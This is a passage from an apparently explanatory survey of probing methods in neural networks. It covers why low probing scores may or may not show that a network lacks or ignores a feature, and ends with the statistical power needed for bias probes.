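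These results, including the 63% score, don't show whether the network could have learned tense from random vectors, because neither training set required tense. In the control dataset tense was useless, and in the ordinary dataset a network could get most of its accuracy without it. To find out, a researcher would have to start the same architecture from random vectors and train it on a task that requires tense, as Hermann and Lampinen did for shape. If the score rose to 90%, the claim that the network can't learn tense this way would be false. If it stayed at 63%, the claim would become more plausible, though too little data could also be the reason.

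A low score is likely in any case because these encoders treat each word as a single unit, without access to the "-ed" ending that "barked" and "walked" share. The two words start with unrelated random vectors, and training moves them closer together only if treating the words alike reduces the error on enough sentence pairs. The probing test uses new main verbs, so if the vectors are still unrelated, learning to classify "walked" as past doesn't help a probe classify "barked". The probe has to rely on other clues, such as "was", "had" or a second verb in the same tense. The 63% score may largely reflect those clues.

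### A letter that carries no information

Word vectors can't fully explain these results, because the encoders with random vectors still scored above 50% on tense when they did not need it. Ravichander and colleagues studied this incidental encoding with their artificial task, in which the hypothesis follows if both strings begin with the same letter. The strings contain up to 30 letters, each *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* somewhere after the first letter, according to one of four rules, and trained an encoder on 20,000 pairs for each rule. They then trained a classifier on new strings to detect *c* from each encoder's vectors.

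| Where *c* appears | Accuracy at detecting *c* (%) |
|---|---|
| In a random half of the strings | 90.3 |
| In premises that begin with *a* | 93.6 |
| In premises and hypotheses that begin with *a* | 91.1 |
| In both strings whenever the hypothesis follows | 100.0 |

The encoders did the main task perfectly under all four rules. Always giving the most common answer about *c* would be right 50.2% of the time. Only the random rule makes *c* completely irrelevant to the main task. For example, if *c* appears in every premise that begins with *a* and in no others, a network can look for *c* instead of reading the premise's first letter. Even so, random insertions of *c* were easy to detect.

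Ravichander and colleagues conclude that models learn to encode features incidentally. "Learn" may be too strong for the random rule, because they compare trained encoders with one another and with guessing, but not with an untrained encoder. Random weights often preserve much of the input, so the encoder may never have discarded *c*. The perfect score under the last rule does suggest that training adds something when *c* is useful.

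The encoders had from 10 to 600 hidden units, and *c* was harder to detect in the smaller ones. Making the probe bigger, however, did not consistently raise its accuracy. AlexNet's narrowed layers of 29 units would be near the small end of the range of encoder sizes, but the two architectures are too different to compare directly.

In a further experiment, Ravichander and colleagues tried to remove *c* from the encoder's representations. They trained a second classifier, the adversary, to detect *c* during the encoder's training, and trained the encoder both to do its task and to make the adversary fail. In one run with random insertions, the adversary's final accuracy was 47.8%, no better than guessing, but a new classifier trained on the finished encoder detected *c* with 95.3% accuracy. At all six strengths of adversarial training they tried, the new classifier scored at least 90.3%, its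 accuracy without adversarial training. The adversary's low score therefore didn't show that *c* was gone. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular classifier, which is much easier than removing *c*.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies compare probing scores with different baselines. Hermann and Lampinen say that training suppressed unneeded features because the scores fell below those of an untrained network. Ravichander and colleagues say that encoders represent unneeded features because the scores were well above guessing. The image networks' scores met both conditions, and the sentence encoders' scores may well do so too. In Conneau and colleagues' experiment on the same tense task, a BiLSTM trained on inference scored five points below its untrained copy and almost 30 points above guessing.

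The studies also differ in how they vary whether a task needs a feature. In the image experiments, the network could not name an object's shape without information about that shape. Ordinary MultiNLI pairs allow a network to use tense but don't require it. An encoder that gets about 64% of the past-tense pairs right may have learned little or nothing from the ordinary pairs about how tense affects inference. If so, tense was equally unimportant to the networks trained on the two datasets, and it isn't very surprising that the probes gave the same result.

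| Experiment | Task requires the feature | Feature could help but is not required | Feature cannot help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks | Above the untrained baseline | One feature of a redundant pair sometimes below it | Below it, but above chance |
| Tense, pretrained word vectors | Not tested | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Tense, random word vectors | Not tested | 63.8% | 63.1% |

The experiments overlap in the middle column, where the feature is optional. In the image networks, shape was optional when colour also gave the answer, and training sometimes affected it much as it affected a useless feature. In the sentence encoders, tense had almost the same score when it was optional as when it was useless. On this reading the results agree, but Ravichander and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much the score would rise if the task required tense.

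Pretraining accounts for the remaining difference. Hermann and Lampinen's networks started from random weights, so only the architecture and the training task could shape what they encoded. The sentence encoders started with word vectors that already encoded tense, and training on 70,000 pairs did not remove that information. Pretraining explains why both tense scores were high, but not why they were equal, since they were also nearly equal when the word vectors were random.

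### Features that a network needs only some of the time

Later experiments have tested networks that learn several tasks at once. Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, trained recurrent networks on memory tasks. The network sees a series of objects and reports whether the current one matches the object one, two or three steps back in location, category or exact identity, depending on the task. The images first pass through a pretrained ResNet-50, from which classifiers could read all three features with at least 99.5% accuracy, so the recurrent network always received them.

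Classifiers generally decoded the other two features poorly from networks trained on only one, which agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's result. From networks trained on all three, however, they decoded even the features that the current task did not need with more than 85% accuracy, in all three recurrent architectures. These networks received a code for the current task as input, so they had the information needed to drop the other features, but they kept them. An object's identity determines its category, so the features overlap somewhat, but this cannot explain why the networks kept location.

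A task that does not need a feature is therefore a much better explanation for a low score if no other task in training needed it either. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied the reason in transformers. They call a feature useless at a given position if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it. Such a feature can still develop there, because the error signal that changes the weights has three parts:

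- **Direct learning** comes from the error on the next token and makes this position's representation better at predicting it.
- **Pre-caching** comes from errors on later tokens. Later positions can read this one through attention, so training can make it store what they will need.
- **Circuit sharing** comes from errors that do not pass through this representation at all. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that it learns where the feature is useful also runs where it is useless.

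Rofin and colleagues showed that the three parts add up to the whole training signal, then blocked some of them. In one artificial task, the first half of a sequence is random and the second half repeats the first half's most common token. The feature, the most common token so far, doesn't help prediction until the second half begins. The researchers prevented pre-caching by blocking the error signal from later positions, and circuit sharing by giving the two halves separate weights. During the first half, the feature was hardest to read with a probe when both were prevented. Allowing either one made it easier to read.

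Rofin and colleagues then applied this analysis to a transformer trained on Othello moves. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes read those squares more accurately than the others at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, but they still read the others better than chance. The researchers repeated the training run and measured how far each part of the signal had moved the network towards its final encoding of each kind of square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean movement towards the final encoding.

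| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the squares that do not affect the next move, the effect of direct learning is indistinguishable from zero, and the other two parts account for the encoding. This also suggests why Lei and colleagues' multi-feature networks kept every feature. The networks used the same weights for all their tasks, so they were likely to store what they learned for one task during the others too. This explanation does not account for the result for the randomly inserted letter *c*, which was useless at every position in every example.

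### Fine-tuned transformers

Most current models learn a narrow task through fine-tuning, so they start with far more than word vectors. Speech models are a clean test because the speaker's voice matters for some tasks and not for others. In *Normalization through Fine-tuning*, Wang, Yang and Yuan (2025) fine-tuned copies of wav2vec 2.0, a transformer pretrained on recordings of speech, on Mandarin. They trained one copy to recognise the tone of a syllable, another its final (the part after the opening consonant) and another the speaker's sex. They also trained copies on two of these tasks together.

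In the copies trained on a single task, information about the other features declined in the later layers. The last layer of the tone model mixed male and female voices together. The model trained on both tone and sex kept them apart and recognised tones almost as well, with 95.4% accuracy compared with the tone model's 96.0%. Wang and colleagues point out that the tone model therefore had no need to suppress information about sex. Its task just did not reward keeping that information.

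They reduced each representation from 1,024 dimensions to the 100 with the most variation, then calculated how strongly those 100 correlated with the labels, rather than measuring probing accuracy. The reduction could have removed a feature that had weakened but not disappeared, so the decline does not prove that a probe on the full representation would have failed.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, did use probes, on a smaller wav2vec 2.0 model. In the pretrained model, a linear probe identified the speaker from a single short frame of sound with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer, and accuracy rose towards the later layers. It also rose in a copy fine-tuned to identify speakers, but fell in a copy fine-tuned to recognise words. Hermann and Lampinen found the same pattern with an untrained model in place of the pretrained one. The rise in the speaker model is harder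 to interpret than the fall in the word model, because Shen and colleagues fine-tuned and probed the speaker model on the same collection of recordings.

Results for BERT are less consistent. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that most linguistic information survived, with changes about as small as those between fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) fine-tuned BERT and two similar models on MultiNLI and reported a significant loss of linguistic information in their final layers. These findings can both be right if the loss is mostly in the top layers. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that BERT's third layer changed little in fine-tuning, the sixth began to adapt to the new task, and the twelfth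 largely lost general linguistic features. Features the new task doesn't need are therefore most likely to be hard to find when a probe reads only the last layer of a fine-tuned model.

Probing accuracy can also decline after fine-tuning for reasons other than the feature's irrelevance to the task. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) found that, whatever the task, probing scores moved further from those of the pretrained model as the fine-tuning dataset grew, because of the number of training steps rather than the variety of examples. Fine-tuning the model again on another task with a similar amount of data could reverse the change, which suggests that at least some of the information was easy to restore. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) also found that the direction and size of the change depended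 on the combination of model, fine-tuning task and probing task, and cautions against treating every change as a gain or loss of knowledge. To attribute a decline to irrelevance, researchers need to compare the model with one trained for equally long on a task that needs the feature. Ravichander and colleagues' samples of equal size serve the same purpose.

Large language models can also keep distinctions that their fine-tuning data do not require. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. They trained some copies on random sequences of valid actions and others on plans from a program that looks for short solutions. To imitate the program's plans, a model must find a good next action, but it need not know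 which other actions are allowed.

Emami and colleagues used two tests of whether the model distinguishes valid actions from invalid ones. The first measured how often the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. In the block-stacking task, copies trained on random sequences did so for 80% of the test plans, compared with 9% for copies trained on efficient plans. The second test used linear probes trained to tell valid actions from invalid ones. Because often more than 90% of the actions were invalid, the probes were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted valid actions that are valid with the share of valid actions that the probe finds. A probe that always answers "invalid" gets an F1 of 0, and a perfect probe gets 1. The probes reached an F1 of about 1 in the middle and upper layers, regardless of which plans the model was trained on.

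Probes could therefore easily distinguish valid from invalid actions in models whose output hardly reflected the distinction. The comparison does not establish that the models learned it from fine-tuning on efficient plans. Gemma had already been trained on vast amounts of text and code, and it may have encoded much of what the probes found before fine-tuning, as the pretrained word vectors already encoded tense.

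A feature can also score low when the task does depend on it, as happened with the same models. Their goal was to build a particular stack of blocks, and they reached it in 97% of the test problems. Linear probes detected with perfect accuracy whether the arm that moves the blocks was empty, but they did badly at identifying which block was on top of which. Emami and colleagues suggest that the labels may partly explain this difference, because the arm is empty about half the time, whereas the labels for other facts are much less balanced.

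## Features that a model uses but a probe barely detects

A network may use a feature despite a low probing score, because the network may read the feature better than the probe does. The score would rule out use if it showed that the network did not carry the information at all, but a low score can also mean that the probe failed to extract it.

The assumption can fail because the probe reads the wrong layer. In the earlier example of an inference dataset, the hypothesis follows exactly when its tense matches the premise's. Once a network has compared the tenses, its last layer needs to hold only the result, which isn't enough to recover the premise's tense. A probe for that tense would fail at the last layer because the tense is missing there, even though the network used it earlier. A feature can also be present in the probed layer but be too faint for the probe to detect, or be in a form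 that only the network's later layers can read.

### Features learned equally well but represented unequally

In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with strings of 32 digits, the network could predict the single label from an easy feature and ignore a hard one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave each feature its own output. They trained one output of a four-layer network to give the value of a single digit, and the other to indicate whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining digits were noise. After training, both outputs were always correct on new strings, so the network must have been using both features.

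They then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the outputs each feature explains. Let φ be the representation of an input, minus the average representation, and let φ̂ be the best linear prediction of φ from the feature's value alone. The share of variance explained is

*R*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − E‖φ − φ̂‖<sup>2</sup> / E‖φ‖<sup>2</sup>.

In a follow-up paper, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that the share was over 50% for the easy feature and only about 5% for the hard one.

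These percentages measure how much of the representation's variance the feature explains, not how accurately a probe can predict the feature from the representation. A probe can perfectly decode a feature that explains only 5% of the variance. The hard feature must have been linearly decodable, because the model output it through a linear layer. With enough data, a linear probe on the full layer should therefore have scored close to 100%.

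Low variance makes a feature easier for a probe to miss. For a feature with two equally common values, the variance explained is proportional to the square of the distance between the two average representations. If the easy feature explains ten times as much variance as the hard one, its averages are about three times as far apart (√10 ≈ 3.2). To separate the hard feature's values with the same confidence, a probe needs weights about three times as large, which makes a regularisation penalty on squared weights ten times as large.

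A probe is more likely to miss such a feature if researchers first reduce the representation to the few directions with the most variation. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions in one network, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. A probe trained on the top two directions would have missed a feature that the network used for every input.

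The researchers also checked that the network used the encodings they had measured. For each feature, they subtracted the average pattern for one value from the average pattern for the other, then added multiples of this difference to the representations. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every test input without changing its answers about the other feature. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing those about the other. A weakly encoded feature can therefore affect the output as much as a strongly encoded one.

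### What makes a feature faint

The easy feature explains more variance than the hard one partly because the network learns it first. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance due to that feature kept growing while the network learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

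A feature's complexity also matters, because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, each leaving a different pattern in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by every combination of the digits that determine a hard feature. This alone did not close the gap with the easy feature. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's digits explained slightly more variance.

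Rarer features also explained less variance. Lampinen and colleagues compared features present in 50% of the examples with equally difficult ones present in 10%. They suggest that networks learn common features earlier because they receive more updates about them. But part of the difference follows from the formula for variance. If a feature is present with probability *p*, and the average representations with and without it are a distance *d* apart, it accounts for a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*<sup>2</sup>. At equal distance, the rare feature would account for only 0.09/0.25, or 36%, as much variance as the common one.

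In transformers that read a string of letters and then reported eight of its features one after another, the features they reported earlier generally explained more variance just before the output. The order made little difference in the part of the transformer that reads the input.

These tendencies have exceptions. ResNet image networks represented shape more strongly than colour when they classified single objects, although they learned shape more slowly. Some small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. Researchers therefore can't simply correct a probing score for a feature's complexity or frequency.

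### Is "bias" the right word?

In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues ask whether these differences should count as biases. They acknowledge that the features require different computations, and that the differences in variance have consequences, such as how large a change it takes to reverse an answer. But they argue that the differences still bias researchers' conclusions, because many common methods treat variance as a sign of importance. This seems right for probing. A network can work properly while representing a feature with little variance, and a researcher who infers from the low variance that the network doesn't use the feature has made a mistake.

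In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues warn that the field may end up studying the features that are easiest to detect. Experiments that alter a network's activations do not fully solve this problem, because researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose what to alter. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of another. The researchers therefore recommend characterising a network's behaviour as completely as possible. In their own experiment, the outputs were enough to show that the network used the hard feature, regardless of how its activations looked.

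Lampinen and colleagues also discuss homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result stays encrypted, so a system could use a feature at every step while keeping it in a form designed to be unreadable. This shows that a system can use a feature without storing it in a readable format, but not that networks are likely to do so. Homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical purposes, and they suggest that similar practical limits may push networks towards simpler formats.

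### A sequence that ordinary probes cannot read

Probes can also fail on a much less exotic code. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The network reads the sequence into one state vector and then reproduces it from that vector, so the vector must contain the sequence. Networks with 64 units reproduced 97% of test sequences exactly, but neither linear nor multilayer probes could decode the sequence from the same vector.

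These networks store every symbol in the same directions and mark its position by magnitude. In a one-dimensional version with the symbols +1 and −1, a network could store three symbols as *h* = *s*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*s*<sub>2</sub> + 0.01*s*<sub>3</sub>. The sign of *h* gives the first symbol. After subtracting that symbol, the sign of what remains gives the second. The trained network works similarly. It outputs the strongest symbol, receives it back as input and removes it from the state. The probes failed because they had to predict all the symbols at once, but a probe that removed the symbols one by one was almost perfect.

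Csordás and colleagues confirmed this explanation by subtracting one symbol from the state and adding another, both at the magnitude for the chosen position. The network then output the sequence with only that symbol replaced 87% of the time, compared with 21% when they left out the learned scaling. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, used only this code, while those with 512 or more gave each position its own directions. It is not known whether large language models use anything similar.

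### The logit lens and function vectors

For language models, the most striking claim of use without detection comes from Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which combines two techniques.

The first is the logit lens, the method behind Billa's linear readout. It takes the vector at an earlier layer and applies the language model's final step to it, normalising the vector and multiplying it by the output matrix. The lens shows which tokens would score highest if the model skipped its remaining layers, and it needs no training.

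The second technique is the function vector, which makes a model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. To build one, Nadaf ran a model on 15 prompts that each contained five worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new input, such as another country. Nadaf then ran the 15 new inputs without the examples, averaged the activations at the last token in each set, and subtracted the average without examples from the average with them. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations for a prompt without examples often makes the model respond as if the examples were there.

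Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, including giving antonyms, past tenses and first letters. The logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer, it ranked the correct token in the top ten for more than 10% of inputs. Steering, which means adding the function vector, counted as successful if it worked more than 10% of the time.

| Combinations of task and model | Steering works | Steering fails |
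|---|---|---|
| Logit lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not read it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found more answers that steering could produce but the lens could not read than the reverse, which Nadaf had expected to find. The paper reports 10 such combinations in its main count and 14 in another. For capitals on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right answer 88% of the time with the best prompt wording, while the lens never got above 5.6%.

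Nadaf then trained a two-layer nonlinear probe for each combination, with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. The probes recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 combinations. The clearest case was naming a word's first letter on an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model, where the lens reached 8.1%, the probe 91.2% and the control 34.6%. In the other five combinations, no method recovered the answer.

### Was the answer there before the vector?

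The lens and the probe read activations from runs without the function vector, but the model gave its correct answers in runs with it. Steering therefore changed what the experiment was trying to detect. Pressing the square-root key on a calculator that shows 9 produces 3, but the calculator wasn't already storing a 3. Similarly, the vector may cause the later layers to look up a capital. Without steering, Llama gave the right capital for 8% of bare prompts, compared with 84% after five examples. The model could therefore find capitals, but it may seldom have done so for a bare prompt.

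Nadaf also interprets the vectors as instructions rather than answers. Passing a function vector through the logit lens gives mostly meaningless tokens, even for vectors that work more than 90% of the time. If this interpretation is right, the unsteered activations need not have contained the answer, and the lens's negative result may have been correct.

The scoring rules also exaggerate the gap. The lens is scored only on the next token, while the steered model gets credit if the answer appears anywhere in the first few tokens it generates, up to five for capitals. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, yet on the first-letter task the lens scored 0% at every layer while unsteered Llama scored 17%. Even after steering for capitals, the lens never scored above 7.8% at later layers. The right capital must therefore usually have appeared after the first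 token, unless the lens was scored on the wrong form of it, such as one without the leading space.

The five remaining failures are not good evidence that the answers were unreadable either. Three concern the typical colour of an object. There were only about eight colours, and the probe got credit if the right one was among its ten best guesses, so it could score highly by listing every colour. It scored 82 to 88%, but the control did at least as well. As with Hewitt and Liang's syntax result, the control's performance makes the probe's score uninformative, but it does not show that the colour is absent.

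The probe also failed on answers that were easy to read. On the base Gemma-2 model, the lens found the capital for 93% of countries, while the nonlinear probe found none. The probe probably failed because Nadaf tested it on countries it had not seen, and most of their capitals never appeared among its training answers. Since it missed so many answers that the lens could read, its failure on other answers cannot show that they are unreadable.

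To show that a model uses a feature that a probe misses, researchers would have to test whether the model uses it in the same unsteered runs that the probe is applied to. They could take two inputs that differ only in that feature and copy part of the representation from one run into the other. If the output changes in the way expected from the feature, and an equally large unrelated change has no such effect, the copied part must have carried information that the model can use. Copying, like steering, adds information to a run, but the copied information comes from the model's ordinary processing of the other input, so a probe that fails on those representations has missed information they contain.

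### Four combinations of accuracy and use

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, made this kind of comparison in a vision transformer that counts shapes. The network has a representation for each image patch and another, called the class token, from which it makes its prediction. Huang and Chang copied representations between images with different counts and trained linear probes to decode the count from the same places.

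The researchers took an object that appeared in both a two-object image and a one-object image, and copied its middle-layer representation from the first image into the second. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, although a linear probe could read the count only weakly from such representations. But the exact count may have been missing from them. When the first image had three objects, copying one object's representation raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the representation may have carried only a rough signal that there were more objects. The recurrent network is therefore a clearer example of a model using a feature that probes miss.

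A network may also not use a feature that a probe reads well. In the final layers of the same vision transformer, probes read the count from the objects' representations with over 90% accuracy, but copying those representations no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a less clear-cut result in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of the model's outputs, while removing the same number of features that the probe and model shared changed up to 27%. Removing random features changed 1%.

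It is also hard to show that a model does not use a feature. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open, and removing the directions it relied on did not reduce the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell by 97 percentage points when the network was stopped from attending to the bracket it had to close. Further interventions suggested that the removed directions help to compute where the network attends, so the network may use them even though removing them did not reduce accuracy.

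The table gives the clearest example of each combination. "Used" means that the network uses the feature from the representation that the probe reads.

| Probing accuracy | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| High | Count in the class token, final layers: copying it changes the answer | Count in the objects' representations, final layers: copying them changes nothing |
| Low | Symbol sequence in the small recurrent network: editing it changes the output as predicted 87% of the time | Count in the class token, early layers: copying it changes nothing |

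A feature's place in the table depends on the probe as well as the network. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network belongs in the top left if a well-trained probe reads the whole layer, but in the bottom left if the probe reads only the two directions with the most variation. Nadaf's experiment did not test whether the unsteered models used the answers, so its ten combinations cannot be placed in the table yet.

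## When a probing test is too weak for its failure to count

A probe may miss a feature because researchers used too few examples, chose unsuitable inputs, or read the wrong part of the network. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a feature of a given strength. The definition includes strength because any finite test will usually miss a feature that is faint enough. A test with 80% power for features of a given strength misses them 20% of the time. In the earlier Bayesian example, this miss rate determined how much a low score counted.

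### Three scores for one model

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* by Hai and Li introduces its theory of statistical power with an imaginary auditor who wants to certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. She trains a linear probe to separate sentences about men from sentences about women and measures its AUC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair with one sentence from each class. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

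On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", her probe has an AUC of 1.0. On realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, it has an AUC of 0.70. On a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer demographic mentions, the AUC is 0.55, which she can't distinguish from guessing. She probed the same model each time, so the 0.55 is no reason to call the model unbiased.

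### How AUC falls when few inputs carry the feature

In Hai and Li's model, every sentence has a label, but only a share α of sentences contain a word that reveals it, such as "he" or "mother". The representations of these marked sentences form two clusters, one per label. The separation *s* is the distance between the cluster centres in units of the spread within each cluster. If *s* is 8, the two clusters' averages on the best weighted sum of the activations are eight standard deviations apart. The unmarked sentences form a third cluster halfway between the other two, whatever their labels.

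To calculate the AUC, imagine drawing one sentence with each label. If both are marked, their average scores differ by *s*. If only one is marked, they differ by *s*/2. If neither is, the ranking is a coin flip. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the best AUC a linear probe can reach is

AUC = α<sup>2</sup>Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − α)<sup>2</sup>/2,

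where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The table works this out for *s* = 8 and α = 0.3.

| Sentences drawn | Probability | Chance of ranking them correctly | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both marked | 0.09 | Almost 1 | 0.090 |
| One marked | 0.42 | 0.998 | 0.419 |
| Neither marked | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.245 |

The total AUC is about 0.75, whereas it would be almost exactly 1 if every sentence were marked. Encoding gender more strongly would hardly help, because even unlimited separation would raise the AUC to only 0.755 at α = 0.3. A nonlinear probe wouldn't help either, because under these assumptions the law limits every classifier.

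At α = 1, by contrast, any separation above about 4 gives an AUC of more than 0.997, so perfect scores on fully marked sentences can't show which of two models encodes gender more strongly.

### How many examples are enough?

Let *n* be the number of labelled examples held out for testing, half from each class. It does not include the examples that train the probe. If the probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, the measured AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3*n*). For a test with false-positive rate δ to have power 1 − γ, the signal must satisfy

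AUC − 0.5 ≥ (*z*<sub>1−δ</sub> + *z*<sub>1−γ</sub>) / √(3*n*),

where *z*<sub>*q*</sub> is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *q*. The AUC rises steadily with α, so for each *n* and *s* there is a smallest detectable share, the detection threshold α\*. Solving for *n* instead gives the number of examples required:

*n* ≥ (*z*<sub>1−δ</sub> + *z*<sub>1−γ</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / (3(AUC − 0.5)<sup>2</sup>).

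Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% false-positive rate and wants 80% power. The two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is about 6.18. If *s* is 8 and 5% of the sentences are marked, the law gives an AUC of 0.5485. She therefore needs 6.18 / (3 × 0.0485<sup>2</sup>), or about 875 held-out sentences. If 30% of the sentences were marked, she would need only 32.

For weak signals, Hai and Li simplify the threshold to

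α\* ≈ 2.05(*z*<sub>1−δ</sub> + *z*<sub>1−γ</sub>) / (*s*√*n*).

At *s* = 1 and α = 0.3, this shortcut gives a sample size of 289 examples, and the full formula gives 311. But the shortcut assumes that doubling *s* always helps, and it barely helps once *s* is above about 6. In the auditor's case, the shortcut would give a sample size of only 162 sentences, leaving her with about 28% power instead of 80%.

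The next table applies the full formula to *s* = 8 with a 5% false-positive rate.

| Share of sentences marked | Power with *n* = 100 | Power with *n* = 300 | Power with *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 15% | 29% |
| 5% | 21% | 42% | 84% |
| 10% | 49% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 30% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The law predicts an AUC of 0.55 when about 5% of sentences are marked. With 100 sentences, the auditor would then have had 21% power, so she would have missed the bias 79% of the time. Her failure to detect it has a Bayes factor of only 0.95/0.79, or 1.2, so it should hardly change her mind. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered". If she still detected nothing with enough sentences, she could report that the model has no linear signal as strong as the *s* she planned for.

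### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the law on four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. They wrote sentences about professions, traits and activities, using markers such as "man" and "woman" or "young employee" and "elderly employee". They then diluted these with randomly labelled sentences about a "person" or an "individual".

With only marked sentences, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and bias. When 30% of 300 sentences were marked, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the law's maximum of 0.755. An estimate of *s* from the marked sentences was also used to predict the AUC at nine values of α. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst, gender in BERT.

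This is weaker support for the law than it seems, because the predictions were nearly the same for every model. The estimated separations ranged from 8 to 40, and above about 6.6 the predicted AUC hardly depends on *s*. The labels were also random, so the unmarked sentences could not help. Only the simulated clusters properly tested the role of *s*, and there the law was accurate to within 0.006.

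The real separations may also be smaller than these. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences, *s* fell by roughly half, and for gender in Qwen from 8.3 to 2.8. At *s* = 2.8 and α = 0.05, the auditor would need about 1,850 sentences instead of 875.

Even that is a minimum, since the formula assumes the best possible linear probe. On simulated data with weak signals, trained probes needed a share of marked examples, α, 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold. The required *n* grows with the inverse square of α, so detecting the same share would take four to six times as many examples. Cross-validation, which tests each part of the data with a probe trained on the rest, also made chance scores vary up to 1.31 times as much as the formula assumes. Hai and Li allow for a factor of 1.4, which nearly doubles the required sample.

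### What the law assumes

The law assumes that the clusters are normally distributed with the same spread, that the unmarked sentences lie midway between the marked ones, and that the unmarked sentences' representations carry no information about their labels. The midpoint assumption held reasonably well in 22 of the 24 combinations. The exceptions were religion in two sizes of GPT-2, but the law's predictions were no worse there than elsewhere.

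The last assumption is the most doubtful for ordinary text. Hai and Li took unmarked sentences about 16 professions and labelled each profession as male- or female-dominated. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. When they made the labels of unmarked sentences partly follow these stereotypes, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as the marked share shrank, instead of falling towards 0.5. An auditor who counts only explicit markers may therefore underestimate how many sentences carry a gender signal.

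Researchers can also estimate power without a theory of clusters by planting effects of known size and counting how often the test finds them. *Excess Separability* does this for a probing test of whether a model saw benchmark questions in training. In two simulations, the test found 86% and 78% of the planted effects of size 1.5 and all of those of size 3, but it was underpowered for effects below about 1. The paper concludes that a null result needs a "detection floor", the smallest effect the test could reliably have found.

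### Finding a difference between two probes

Many null results in probing are failures to find a difference, for example between a trained network and an untrained one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimate the power of such comparisons. They repeatedly sample from the test data and count how often McNemar's test finds a significant difference. This test ignores the examples that both probes get right or both get wrong. If one probe alone is right on *b* examples and the other alone on *c*, the statistic is

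χ<sup>2</sup> = (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup> / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that *b* is 60 and *c* is 40 in a test of 1,000 sentences. The probes differ by two percentage points and χ<sup>2</sup> is 4, which is just significant. With 100 sentences and the same proportions, χ<sup>2</sup> is 0.4.

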